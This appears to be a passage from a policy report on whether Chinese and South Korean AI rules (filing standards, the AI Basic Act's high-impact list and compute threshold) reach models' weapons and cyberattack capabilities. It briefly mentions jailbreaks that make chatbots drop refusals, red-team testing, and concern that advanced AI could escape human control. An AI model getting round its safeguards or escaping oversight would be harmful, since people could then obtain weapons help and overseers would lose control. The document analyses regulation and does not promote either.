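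The test is also a poor measure of uplift, because it classifies answers and does not compare what people can do with and without the model. An explanation of how to purify a compound contains none of the 31 risks. SAMR requires the model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or obviously trying to elicit illegal content, and someone who wants a weapon can ask questions that are neither. To test offensive cyber capability, an assessor would have to give the model a vulnerable system and see whether it could break in, but the standard includes no such exercise.

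The rules for training data and for monitoring users have the same gap. A developer must reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", but that term refers mainly to the first 29 risks, so an archive of papers on toxic compounds would pass. The developer also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, but it only has to cover the first two groups, and no rule requires it to include the name of any nerve agent. Under TC260-003, providers were to act against a user after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets providers choose the number.

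CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed the same emphasis when it translated an earlier draft of the standard. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". CSET's translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, mostly uses "safety", because the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less sabotage or deliberate abuse, which includes weapons-making and cyberattack.

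GB/T 45654-2025 is formally only a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, but developers can hardly ignore it in practice because it was meant to support filing and evaluation. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. In a preface to its later translation of the final SAMR standard, CSET wrote that it was unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a fiercely competitive industry.

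### Models that need no filing

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. If the Shanghai company sells its chatbot solely to customers in Europe, it does not have to file the chatbot, however capable the model is. A foreign company that serves the Chinese public must comply, and if it doesn't, the CAC can have other agencies block the service.

Article 2 also exempts companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A drug company could train a model on toxic compounds and let 500 of its chemists use it without filing with the CAC. The exemption also covers the months before a launch, when a developer's staff may be using a model that nobody outside the company has examined. It is less clear whether a developer must file a model that it sells only to other businesses, because the regulators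 counted companies that offer services through programming interfaces as providers but didn't define "the public".

Some public services may also avoid the duty to assess and file. A website that suggests new molecules offers generated content to the public, so the Interim Measures apply. But its owner could reasonably argue that the duty does not, because lists of molecules have no "public opinion properties". This may be the most serious gap for chemical weapons, because the chemistry tool that researchers repurposed to generate toxic molecules was a similarly narrow system.

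The rule for open-weight models is harder to state because the Interim Measures do not mention them. The Measures cover services that generate content, and model weights generate nothing until someone runs them. On the most natural reading, a developer that only posts weights does not have to file anything. Anyone who uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China becomes a provider and must file the chatbot if it can influence public opinion. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer is not a provider.

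Until 2025, the developer had a commercial reason to file anyway. TC260-003 required a provider building on another company's foundation model to choose one already on file, so an unfiled model was of little use to Chinese businesses with public products. The 2025 standard has no such clause. The Interim Measures still require providers to use foundation models with "lawful sources", a much vaguer requirement.

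The tests can still have some effect on open-weight models. Most large developers want to run a public chatbot as well as publish weights, so they have to put the model through the assessment. SAMR's 90% pass mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any outside filter changes it, so a developer has to train some restraint into the model. That restraint stays in the published weights until a user removes it. The standard's requirements for models that run on a user's own device would help much less. They depend on the provider to activate the service, check its output against keywords and send it updates, and someone with downloaded weights can skip all three.

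In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on the weights of very large models. But the Straits Times reports that open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that other open-source exports could get automatic licences.

### What 2026 added

The government started or finished several other measures in 2026, but none yet requires a developer to find out whether its model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

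| Measure | Does it reach capability? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law | Possibly, through risk assessment, but with no test or threshold | In force since 1 January |
| TC260 guide on safe AI applications | Apparently only use | Draft from January |
| Mandatory standard on agents | Apparently only use | Approved for drafting in July; no final text known |
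| Opinions on data rules for AI | Only what a model produces | Draft; comments closed on 6 December |
| AI Law | Undecided | Not enacted |

The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only one of these with full legal force, and it contains China's first statutory article devoted to the safety and development of AI. According to *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*, a commentary by the law professor Zhang (2026), the article says that the state supports basic research and key technologies, and calls for better ethical norms, stronger monitoring and assessment of risks, and new methods of safety regulation. Risk assessment need not depend on a declared use, so a regulator could build a capability test on this article. By itself, the article seems to give developers no specific task. Zhang urges the authorities to clarify the safety duties of research organisations, which suggests that they are not clear yet.

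The amendment may matter more for its penalties. It adds higher levels of liability for companies whose breach of security duties causes "serious" or "especially serious" harm to network security. The Interim Measures apply this law's penalties, so a chatbot provider might now face heavier ones, at least if its failure also breaches those duties. But the heavier penalties apply only after harm has occurred.

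TC260's draft guide on safe AI applications matters least here. It covers how people apply AI, and a guide is not binding on its own, so even a final version would not require developers to test models for weapons knowledge. It is unclear whether TC260 has finished the guide.

The planned standard on agents will be stronger because it is to be mandatory. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest, reported in late July that the Standardization Administration had approved the project, whose title translates as "Basic Security Requirements for the Application of Agents". The CAC is in charge, and China Mobile, the state telephone company, is leading the drafting. The digest describes the standard as filling a gap in public-facing services. This description and the title suggest rules about how companies deploy agents. Like the advice on agents in Framework 3.0, such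 rules would not restrain criminals who run their own. In one such case described in the digest, intruders in the Thai finance ministry's systems used an agent called Hermes for much of the work.

In late November the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that the draft would require AI companies to take reasonable measures against generating content that endangers national security or that the law otherwise forbids. A company that had taken such measures could cite them as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability. Comments closed on 6 December, according to a note by the firm Kangxin, *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). Testing a model for weapons knowledge could therefore help limit a developer's liability, but only if officials come to regard such testing as reasonable and necessary. At present a developer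 that hadn't done it could point out that the filing standard doesn't require it.

The planned AI Law could change much more. China's cabinet announced a plan to draft it in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared (DigiChina, *Forum*, 2023). On 31 July 2026, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up work on the law (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the commission, spoke about AI legislation at a briefing on 3 November. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

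According to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, Wang promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, starting with its development. He also expected developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Such rules could apply before a model is used, and so could reach in-house models, which the Interim Measures do not cover. But Wang also spoke of managing important "application scenarios", which is again a use-based approach, and of transition periods to ease the burden on companies. He reportedly set no capability threshold, and said the government would keep encouraging open AI development until 2030.

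The AI Law was not close to passing. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) lists the bills that leaders of the legislature's Standing Committee reviewed on 4 November. These concerned public-interest lawsuits, Antarctica, water, cross-border corruption and emergency response, and the AI Law was not among them. Chinese bills normally need more than one reading, often months apart, so the law could hardly have passed by December. The one AI text the leaders considered that day was a decision to ratify the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

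## South Korea's list of high-impact uses

South Korea already has a general AI law of the kind China is still drafting. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect a little over a year later. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the Act also applies outside South Korea, so it can cover a foreign chatbot provider with Korean customers. The Act sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold and, separately, for high-impact AI, a category defined by how the AI is used.

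Article 2 sets two conditions for high-impact AI. The system must be able to seriously affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights, and someone must be using it in a listed field. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives ten fields:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- systems for providing and using health care
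- the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones
- the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
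- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

A final item, clause (k), allows the government to add other fields by presidential decree.

In most of these fields, a faulty or unfair system could hurt someone who did not choose it, such as a patient, a loan applicant or a train passenger. The list includes school grading but not chemistry, biology or computer security. The drafters seem to have been thinking much more about accidents and bad decisions than about people misusing a system that works well.

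### How a company finds out whether the list applies

The company first judges for itself whether its system is high-impact. The Ministry of Science and ICT has issued guidelines for this, and *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, describes them as two steps. First, the company checks whether anyone uses the system in a listed field. If so, it considers how serious the impact could be, based on the rights at stake, how far the system raises the risk, and the system's purpose, functions and context. It may also consider benefits and social acceptability.

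"Functions" is the only word here that might lead a company to consider what its model can do. But it is part of the second step, which a company reaches only if its product is in a listed field.

If the company cannot decide whether its system is high-impact, it can ask the ministry for confirmation under Article 33. The ministry has 30 days to answer and can extend that by another 30. The request is optional, according to the ministry's non-binding guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*. A company that considers its system high-impact can carry out the duties without asking, and one that decides it is not does not have to ask anyone to check that conclusion. A Chinese chatbot provider, by contrast, has to submit its assessment to the regulator.

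Anguk Law's *AI Act Applicability Review* (2026), a sample of the paperwork a client might receive, assesses an invented general assistant called Nova Assist, which drafts answers for customer-support staff. The lawyers judge it unlikely to be high-impact because of its present purpose, and advise checking that customers do not use it for important decisions in hiring, finance or medicine. This is a sensible reading of the Act, and the conclusion would be the same if the underlying model could also design a nerve agent.

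The ministry read the category narrowly. In January 2026 it held that no domestic service qualified as high-impact AI, so at first the duties applied to nobody. This is hard to reconcile with the opening of its own guideline on duties, where it says that medicine, finance, education and public administration are adopting high-impact AI. Presumably the ministry had set a high threshold for "serious" impact at the second step. It was also still adjusting its guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records one version on the day the Act took effect and a revised one a week later.

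When the ministry consulted on the draft decree in late 2025, many critics argued that the definition was too narrow, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. Companies, however, complained that regulation would "hinder AI competitiveness".

### Four cases

An AI system that manages a reactor's cooling should qualify as high-impact even on a strict reading, because it helps operate a nuclear facility and a mistake could kill people. If a supplier built the system on a general-purpose model, the ministry's guideline treats that supplier as the developer of a high-impact system, because the supplier has substantially changed the model's purpose. The duties therefore begin with the company that put the model to a listed use.

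An AI system that sets the chlorine dose at a drinking water treatment works also qualifies as high-impact. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a lawyer's guide, defines the test for this field as whether the AI affects safety or quality decisions in producing drinking water, and a system that sets the dose clearly does. A system that only prints the water company's bills does not qualify.

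A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent arguably meets the first condition, since its answers could endanger many lives. It fails the second, because explaining chemistry to the public is not a listed field. The nearest listed fields are health care and medical devices, and making a nerve agent falls under neither. If a supplier used the same model, with the same knowledge of nerve agents, to build a diagnostic assistant for a hospital, that assistant could well be high-impact AI.

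An outside attacker might use a commercial coding assistant to find exploitable flaws in a water company's network. The duties for high-impact AI fall on businesses that provide such AI or products based on it. They don't apply to the assistant's provider, which offered only a coding tool, or to the attacker, who is only a user. This is the case even though one could argue that an attack which changes the chlorine dose uses AI "in" the production of drinking water.

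The fourth case comes closest to being covered by the list when the water company itself runs the model to test the controls of its treatment works. Even then, the company could argue that testing supports production without being part of it. If the ministry disagreed, the duties would apply to the people trying to repair the network but still not to the person trying to break in.

So the list protects nuclear and water facilities from faults in the AI they run, but not from AI that helps an outsider attack them.

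### Could clause (k) reach the last two cases?

Clause (k) covers other fields with a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights, but only if a presidential decree names them. An official who receives a complaint about the chatbot can't decide that weapons advice is close enough to the existing fields to count. The government would first have to choose which field to name and amend the decree.

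Adding "weapons development" to the list would be useless, since no honest provider offers AI for that use. "Chemical research" would be better because it could cover narrow software for designing molecules, though not a chatbot sold for office work. "Security testing" would mostly cover companies that sell to defenders, but not a general coding assistant.

To cover both cases, the decree would have to name something like "general-purpose assistants", which is more a kind of product than a field of use. The Act's wording might barely allow this, since medical devices are products too. But the provider would then have to meet duties designed for loan decisions and reactors even when a student asked for help with an essay. The government could write lighter duties for such assistants, but it would then be regulating general models through a list meant for specific fields of use.

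The government does not appear to have tried. In May 2026, it proposed changes to the decree that included a new procedure for public purchasing of AI and a wider definition of people who have difficulty using AI, adding job seekers and farmers among others, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The lawyer's screening guide, current to August 2026, still lists ten fields.

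### Which duties would hinder a malicious user?

Article 34 lists the measures a provider of high-impact AI must take, and the ministry's guideline describes them in detail. Most of these measures would do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

| Duty | What it involves | Effect on a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Identifying, assessing and reducing risks over the system's whole life | Real, if the plan covers misuse |
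| Explanation | Explaining results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as technically possible | None |
| User protection | Measures to protect the people who use the system | Small, and the malicious person may be the user |
| Human oversight | People with the authority to step in when something goes wrong | Useful at a plant, weak for a popular chatbot |
| Records | Keeping evidence of the measures taken for five years | None beforehand, and little afterwards |

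Article 34 also includes any measures the national AI committee decides on. Separately, the provider must tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI, and must publish the main points of its plans, though it may leave out trade secrets.

Human oversight would help most in the first two cases. If an intruder tampered with the system that doses chlorine, an engineer with authority to take over could prevent an accident. The ministry does not expect someone to watch every system constantly. Where the risk is low enough, it accepts oversight in which people step in only in exceptional situations. Nobody could read every answer from a chatbot with millions of conversations before it appeared, so the provider would need software to flag suspicious ones.

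Providers must keep proof that they carried out the required measures, which is different from logging what each user asked. An inspector could use this proof to check whether a company had a risk plan, but a detective trying to identify a user who asked about nerve agents would need other records.

For the risk management plan, the ministry advises companies that deploy AI to try to assess the risks of misuse as well as breakdowns. Companies that build on open-source models should look for known "jailbreaks", which are ways to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They should also run red-team tests, in which testers attack the model, and add filters where they cannot change the model. These measures could make it harder to get a nerve agent recipe from a chatbot.

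The ministry gives responsible scaling policies as an example, an idea from METR, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance how capable a model can become before its existing safeguards are no longer enough. If the model passes that point, the developer stops deploying it or making it more capable until the safeguards improve. This is close to what a government worried about weapons would want, but the ministry presents it only as an illustration. The guideline it appears in is for companies whose systems are already on the list, so it does not apply to the provider of the chatbot in the third case.

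Even for listed systems, the duties are looser than the term "risk management" suggests. Article 34 allows the ministry to publish detailed standards and recommend that companies follow them. None of the listed measures expressly requires a company to withhold a system with a dangerous capability, although a company with a good risk plan might remove a function. Article 35 requires providers only to make an effort to assess a high-impact product's effects on people's basic rights before offering it, as the guideline *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026) sets out. Public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed this way, which gives companies that sell to the state a reason to do the assessment.

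### The exclusion for defence and national security

Article 4 excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. Such systems are exempt from the whole Act, including the list and the compute threshold. A model that the military trained solely to predict the effects of chemical weapons could therefore be exempt even if it contained far more dangerous knowledge than any public chatbot. Military secrecy is an understandable reason for the exclusion, but any checks on such a model then have to come from the military's own rules or from other laws.

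The word "only" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. If a company sells the same flaw-finding tool to the army and to banks, the Act still applies to the tool because it has a civilian use. The company may still have no high-impact duties, because finding flaws in software is not a listed use.

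## South Korea's compute threshold and the duties it triggers

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act covers high-performance AI, the usual name for models trained with a very large amount of computation. That amount doesn't depend on the purpose the provider declares, so the provider of a chatbot that explains nerve agents may have duties under Article 32 even if the country's high-impact duties don't apply.

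### Three conditions, all required

The Enforcement Decree, the government regulation that fills in the Act's details, sets three conditions for Article 32. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, gives them in English in its comments to the Ministry of Science and ICT:

1. The cumulative compute used to train the AI is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. The developer "constructed and operated" the AI with the "most advanced AI technology".
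3. The AI poses a risk of "widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights".

A model has to meet all three tests. In a press release on the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials described the second and third as additional tests for a model that has already reached the compute threshold. These two tests can therefore only exclude models from the rule, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is not covered, however advanced or dangerous it is.

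The ministry followed foreign examples in choosing the figure. Its release cites California's frontier AI law, which also uses 10^26, and the EU AI Act, which uses 10^25. The English version and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act: Seeking Balance Between Industry Innovation and Social Risk* (2026) both mistakenly describe the threshold as operations "per second", which is a measure of computer speed. The threshold is the total number of operations over the whole of training.

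The other two conditions have no numbers, and in July 2026 the Stimson Center's essay still called the standard for high-performance AI unclear. In August the ministry was consulting on a draft Notice, which sets binding rules for carrying out Article 32. The draft defines "risk" as the likelihood and possible severity of harm to someone's life, body or fundamental rights. This clarifies the third condition a little, because even a small chance of a mass poisoning could count as a serious risk. But BSA, which complains about several undefined terms in the draft, quotes no definition of "most advanced" or "widespread".

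### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute with a standard formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so N can be much smaller than a model's advertised size.

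The 6 comes from two steps. To predict the next token, the computer performs about 2 operations for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more.

Here are two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 500 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 100 trillion | 30 trillion |
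| Compute (6 × N × D) | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compared with 10^26 | 3 times the threshold | About 14 times below it |

To reach the threshold, Model B's developer would have to train it on about 417 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the operations a model uses to compare tokens with one another. A developer whose estimate was close to 10^26 would need an exact count, but these two developers would not.

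### What counts towards the total

The formula covers the main training run. Developers then refine the model, and the total depends on which refinements they have to count. According to BSA, the draft Notice counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular task.

That phrase does not mention reinforcement learning, but the method almost certainly counts because it changes the model's parameters. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it towards the successful ones. Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter to produce and another 6 to learn from. If Model B produced 10 trillion tokens and learned from all of them, that would add 8 × 40 billion × 10 trillion, or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its total would rise to about 1.04 × 10^25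 FLOP, just above the EU's figure but only about a tenth of South Korea's.

It is less clear how to count distillation, the developers' term for training on another model's outputs. If Model A generated 5 trillion of Model B's training tokens, it would have used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to do so, and officials could count that compute as data preparation. Even then, Model B's total would be only 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP.

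Model B would be well over the threshold if the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Model A also counted. The quoted wording does not settle whether it counts, but the more natural reading is that it does not, because that computation trained a different model. Counting it would also be impractical, since a developer that bought the outputs from a competitor could not know how much compute the competitor had used. On that reading, Model B could acquire much of Model A's chemistry knowledge without getting any closer to the Article 32 threshold.

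A developer may also exclude computation that made "no substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. This is reasonable for a failed training run that was discarded, but a developer slightly above the threshold would have an incentive to describe some of its other work as unhelpful too. BSA notes that the draft doesn't define a substantial contribution.

The draft also covers companies that modify someone else's model. For example, a company might take a base model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and add 6 × 10^24 of its own. That brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26, so the company takes on all the duties of Article 32 if the model meets the other conditions and the change counts as a "substantial modification", another undefined term. The original developer has none of these duties, although it did 94% of the training.

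BSA objects that the modifying company cannot see the base model's training data or earlier test results, and wants to limit that company's duties to the risks from its own changes. The objection is partly fair, since a company cannot document another company's decisions. But the modifying company can test the finished model for weapons knowledge without seeing the training data. Under BSA's proposal, nobody would have to assess the knowledge already in the base model, because its developer would still be below the threshold.

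### Did no model qualify in January 2026?

Shortly before the Act took effect, the ministry told reporters that Article 32 did not yet apply to anyone. The Korea Herald reported that the government believed no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reported this as a claim that no model in the world did.

On compute alone, this looks wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of training runs, estimates that the American company xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3 and 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, both released in 2025. These outside estimates could be some way off, but they would have to be more than four times too high for either model to fall below the threshold.

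The other two conditions may explain the difference. Officials said they would consider a model's design goal and degree of risk as well as its compute, according to the broadcaster SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* (2026).

The condition on the "most advanced" technology could explain why some models were excluded. Grok-3 was almost a year old by then, and newer models had overtaken it. If the ministry reads the condition this way, a model can fall outside Article 32 once a competitor releases a better one, even though its chemistry capability hasn't changed. But the condition can't exclude every model, since some model is always the most advanced. If that model had also passed 10^26 FLOP, only the condition on widespread harm could have excluded it.

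That judgment would be surprising, because several developers took precautions in 2025 to keep their models from helping novices make weapons. A ministry that had examined those models would have needed strong evidence to conclude that they posed no risk of widespread harm, and the reports of the briefing mention none.

The reference to a "design goal" is also a concern. An office assistant's design goal is office work, so if officials gave that goal much weight, they would again be judging a model by its declared purpose.

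A simpler possibility is that the ministry had no compute figures it trusted. Developers rarely publish them, and officials might reasonably hesitate to impose legal duties based on an outside estimate. In that case, the government meant only that no developer had shown its model to be over the threshold.

The ministry does not seem to have named a model since. ZDNet Korea's mid-November overview of frontier AI laws, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026), described South Korea's three conditions but mentioned no model or company that met them.

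### What a developer has to do

If a model meets the conditions, its developer must identify, assess and reduce its risks over the whole life cycle, from development to use. The developer must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

These duties suit a general model better than the duties for high-impact AI do, because the risk assessment must cover the period before anyone used the model. But neither Article 32 nor the decree's conditions mention CBRN weapons or cyberattack. Kyunghyang Shinmun describes Article 32 as a response to the risk that very advanced AI could escape human control. That concern overlaps with cyberattack, since an AI agent might break into a network unprompted. It has less to do with uplift, where the model does what a person asks.

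The ministry published a guideline on these duties on the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes it as covering which systems and companies the duties apply to, "reasonably foreseeable risks" across the life cycle, and continuous monitoring. Help with a chemical weapon should count as reasonably foreseeable, since developers identify that risk in their own safety policies. But the guideline is not binding, so any weapons tests it listed would only be advice. A developer could send the minister a long report on bias and privacy with one paragraph on weapons, and officials would have to decide whether that was enough.

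Article 32 also doesn't require the minister's approval before a model is released, or set a level of danger at which the developer has to stop. If a developer's tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer would have to reduce that risk and report what it had done. It would choose the measures itself, at least until the ministry objected.

The draft Notice adds a duty to report incidents. A developer would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of one, describe its initial response within 7 days of that first report, and explain the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days. BSA points out that California normally allows 15 days to report an incident and requires a report within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The group also warns that companies may assess fewer risks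 if they must report every one that materialises.

For weapons and cyberattack, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. The draft defines an incident as a case where "a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause" makes a risk real or seriously harms public safety. If someone tricks a chatbot into dropping its refusals and then poisons people, officials could fairly call the failure of the developer's safeguards a malfunction. It would be harder to call it one if the person got the same help by asking innocent-looking chemistry questions, because the chatbot would have worked as intended.

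A discovery made in testing would not count either, because nothing has happened yet. The developer would include it in the results it submits to the minister, but would not have to report it within 24 hours. A government that wants to act before a dangerous model spreads would probably want that report at least that quickly.

BSA also asks the ministry to confirm that the duties apply to models and not to AI systems, which are finished products that may combine a model with other software. This fits a rule based on training compute, since developers train the model itself. But assessing only the model would miss any abilities it gains from search tools and added software.

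### Orders, fines and the grace period

If a developer ignores Article 32, the ministry would first order it to correct the problem and, if it disobeyed, could fine it up to 30 million won. The ministry can also fine a company for refusing an inspection, and can order it to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley. Companies face no criminal penalties.

The suspension order is the only one of these powers likely to worry a large developer. According to the Stimson Center, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is about $41 million, roughly 2,000 times the Korean maximum. For a company with yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, the Korean maximum is 0.003% of revenue. But suspending a service does little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

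The ministry must also be able to reach the company, so a foreign provider with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it exceeds any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily Korean users. The representative's duties include submitting the results that Article 32 requires. OpenAI and Google both have to appoint one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). A small foreign laboratory that publishes a very large open-weight model might not have to, even though the Act could still apply to the model.

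The ministry is hardly enforcing any of this for now. It promised a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily and Cooley mention only a suspension of penalties, while The Korea Herald reported that the ministry would not carry out investigations either.

The accounts differ partly because the plan expanded over time. In a November 2025 press release, the ministry offered a grace period for fines. In December, BSA asked it to suspend the duties themselves, which are set out in Articles 31 to 36. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry refused. The duties have therefore been in force since January 2026.

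The Korea Herald was right that the ministry had suspended investigations, though not in every case. Just before the Act took effect, the ministry said that both investigations and fines would apply only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or serious violations of human rights, according to another ZDNet Korea report, *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), which cites the ministry's press releases, gives the same account and adds that the pause includes corrective orders. A legal newsletter published by Chambers lists the same exceptions.

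Both of the ministry's examples involve harm that has already happened. If officials learned in December 2026 that a model could help design a nerve agent, but nobody had yet used it that way, they would have to interpret the exception broadly to open an investigation. The grace period can't end before 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

### Is compute a good place to draw the line?

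A compute threshold is easy to apply. The developer of Model A can use simple arithmetic to work out, before training starts, that the model will pass 10^26 FLOP. Testing a model for weapons knowledge, by contrast, requires specialists and a finished model. The threshold's early warning is particularly useful for open-weight models.

The threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford a training run of that size. It is a definite number, unlike the registration threshold in China's Framework 1.0.

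The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Model B could be more useful to a poisoner than a model ten times its size if it learned from Model A's outputs, or if its developer chose its 30 trillion tokens unusually carefully and included a lot of chemistry. Narrow tools fall even further below the threshold. A program that designs toxic molecules needs only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's compute because it does not have to learn to write prose. The compute total also excludes computation used after training to improve a model's answers.

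The government could lower the threshold, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still not cover Model B unless its developer added reinforcement learning. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover Model B, along with many harmless models from smaller companies. The government would also have to keep lowering the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

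A better defence of the threshold is that it gives the government an easy way to choose which models to examine first. The examination then shows whether they are dangerous, so the threshold does not have to measure danger accurately. Some very large models, such as one trained mostly on video, will turn out to be harmless, and their developers need do nothing more. This is a good argument for having a threshold, but it still leaves out Model B. The government would need a second way to cover smaller models that tests or other evidence showed to be dangerous.

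South Korea's Article 32 has no such second way, because its three conditions are joined by "and". A model that poses a risk of widespread harm but falls below the compute threshold is outside the rule. The two vague conditions also weaken the threshold's best feature, certainty. The developer of Model A knows its compute exactly, but can still argue that a competitor's technology is more advanced or that its own model poses no widespread risk. The rule would be stronger if it covered any model that passed the compute threshold or posed a risk of widespread harm, with an exemption for large models that tests had shown to be safe.

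Kim and Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argue in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025) that the Act's compute threshold, like its labelling rules and high-impact category, is more likely to create paperwork than accountability. That is a fair criticism of Article 32, which mostly produces reports. But the ministry can't order a developer to fix a danger it doesn't know about, so a report would be worth having if it covered weapons and cyber capability. The Stimson Center's essay relays a more useful criticism, that the Act should depend more on risk and on what AI systems can do.

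### Proposals to change the rule

In March 2026 the ministry launched a working group on improving the Act, with members from universities, industry and civil society. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should carry them out. BSA asked the ministry to hold back the Notice until the group has finished. Waiting would save companies from preparing for rules that may change, but it would leave them without binding instructions for a duty that has been law since January.

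Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendment bills of their own between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced the most relevant bill on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage "high-risk" AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current law has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models or responding to cyber threats. Depending on how it defined "high-risk", the government could designate Model B regardless of its training compute. But the government would first have to find out that Model B was dangerous, and Article 32 would not require a small developer to report this.

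A bill submitted by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party on 25 June would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. Like China's advice on agents, the bill would not affect attackers who run their own agents.

In early August, the Assembly's science and technology committee had seven of the nine bills, and the other two were open for public comment. ZDNet Korea's overview in mid-November still gave the same three conditions as the law in force.

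## Testing for dangerous capability in China and South Korea

A Chinese developer can file a chatbot with regulators without testing what it knows about nerve agents. In South Korea, Article 32 does not require developers to give the ministry a risk assessment for models below the compute threshold. Any testing of these models for weapons knowledge or cyberattack skills is therefore voluntary. In China, research institutes and developers do most of this testing. South Korea has a state institute that could do it, but it is small and cannot require developers to provide their models.

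### How the Shanghai framework sets its limits

The most complete Chinese scheme is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. They released a second edition in July 2026. The framework is voluntary for developers and separate from TC260's similarly named Framework 2.0.

The Shanghai framework has two kinds of limit. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Yellow lines are early warnings, and a developer whose model crosses one should strengthen the safeguards. Testers use the lines to place each model in a green, yellow or red zone.

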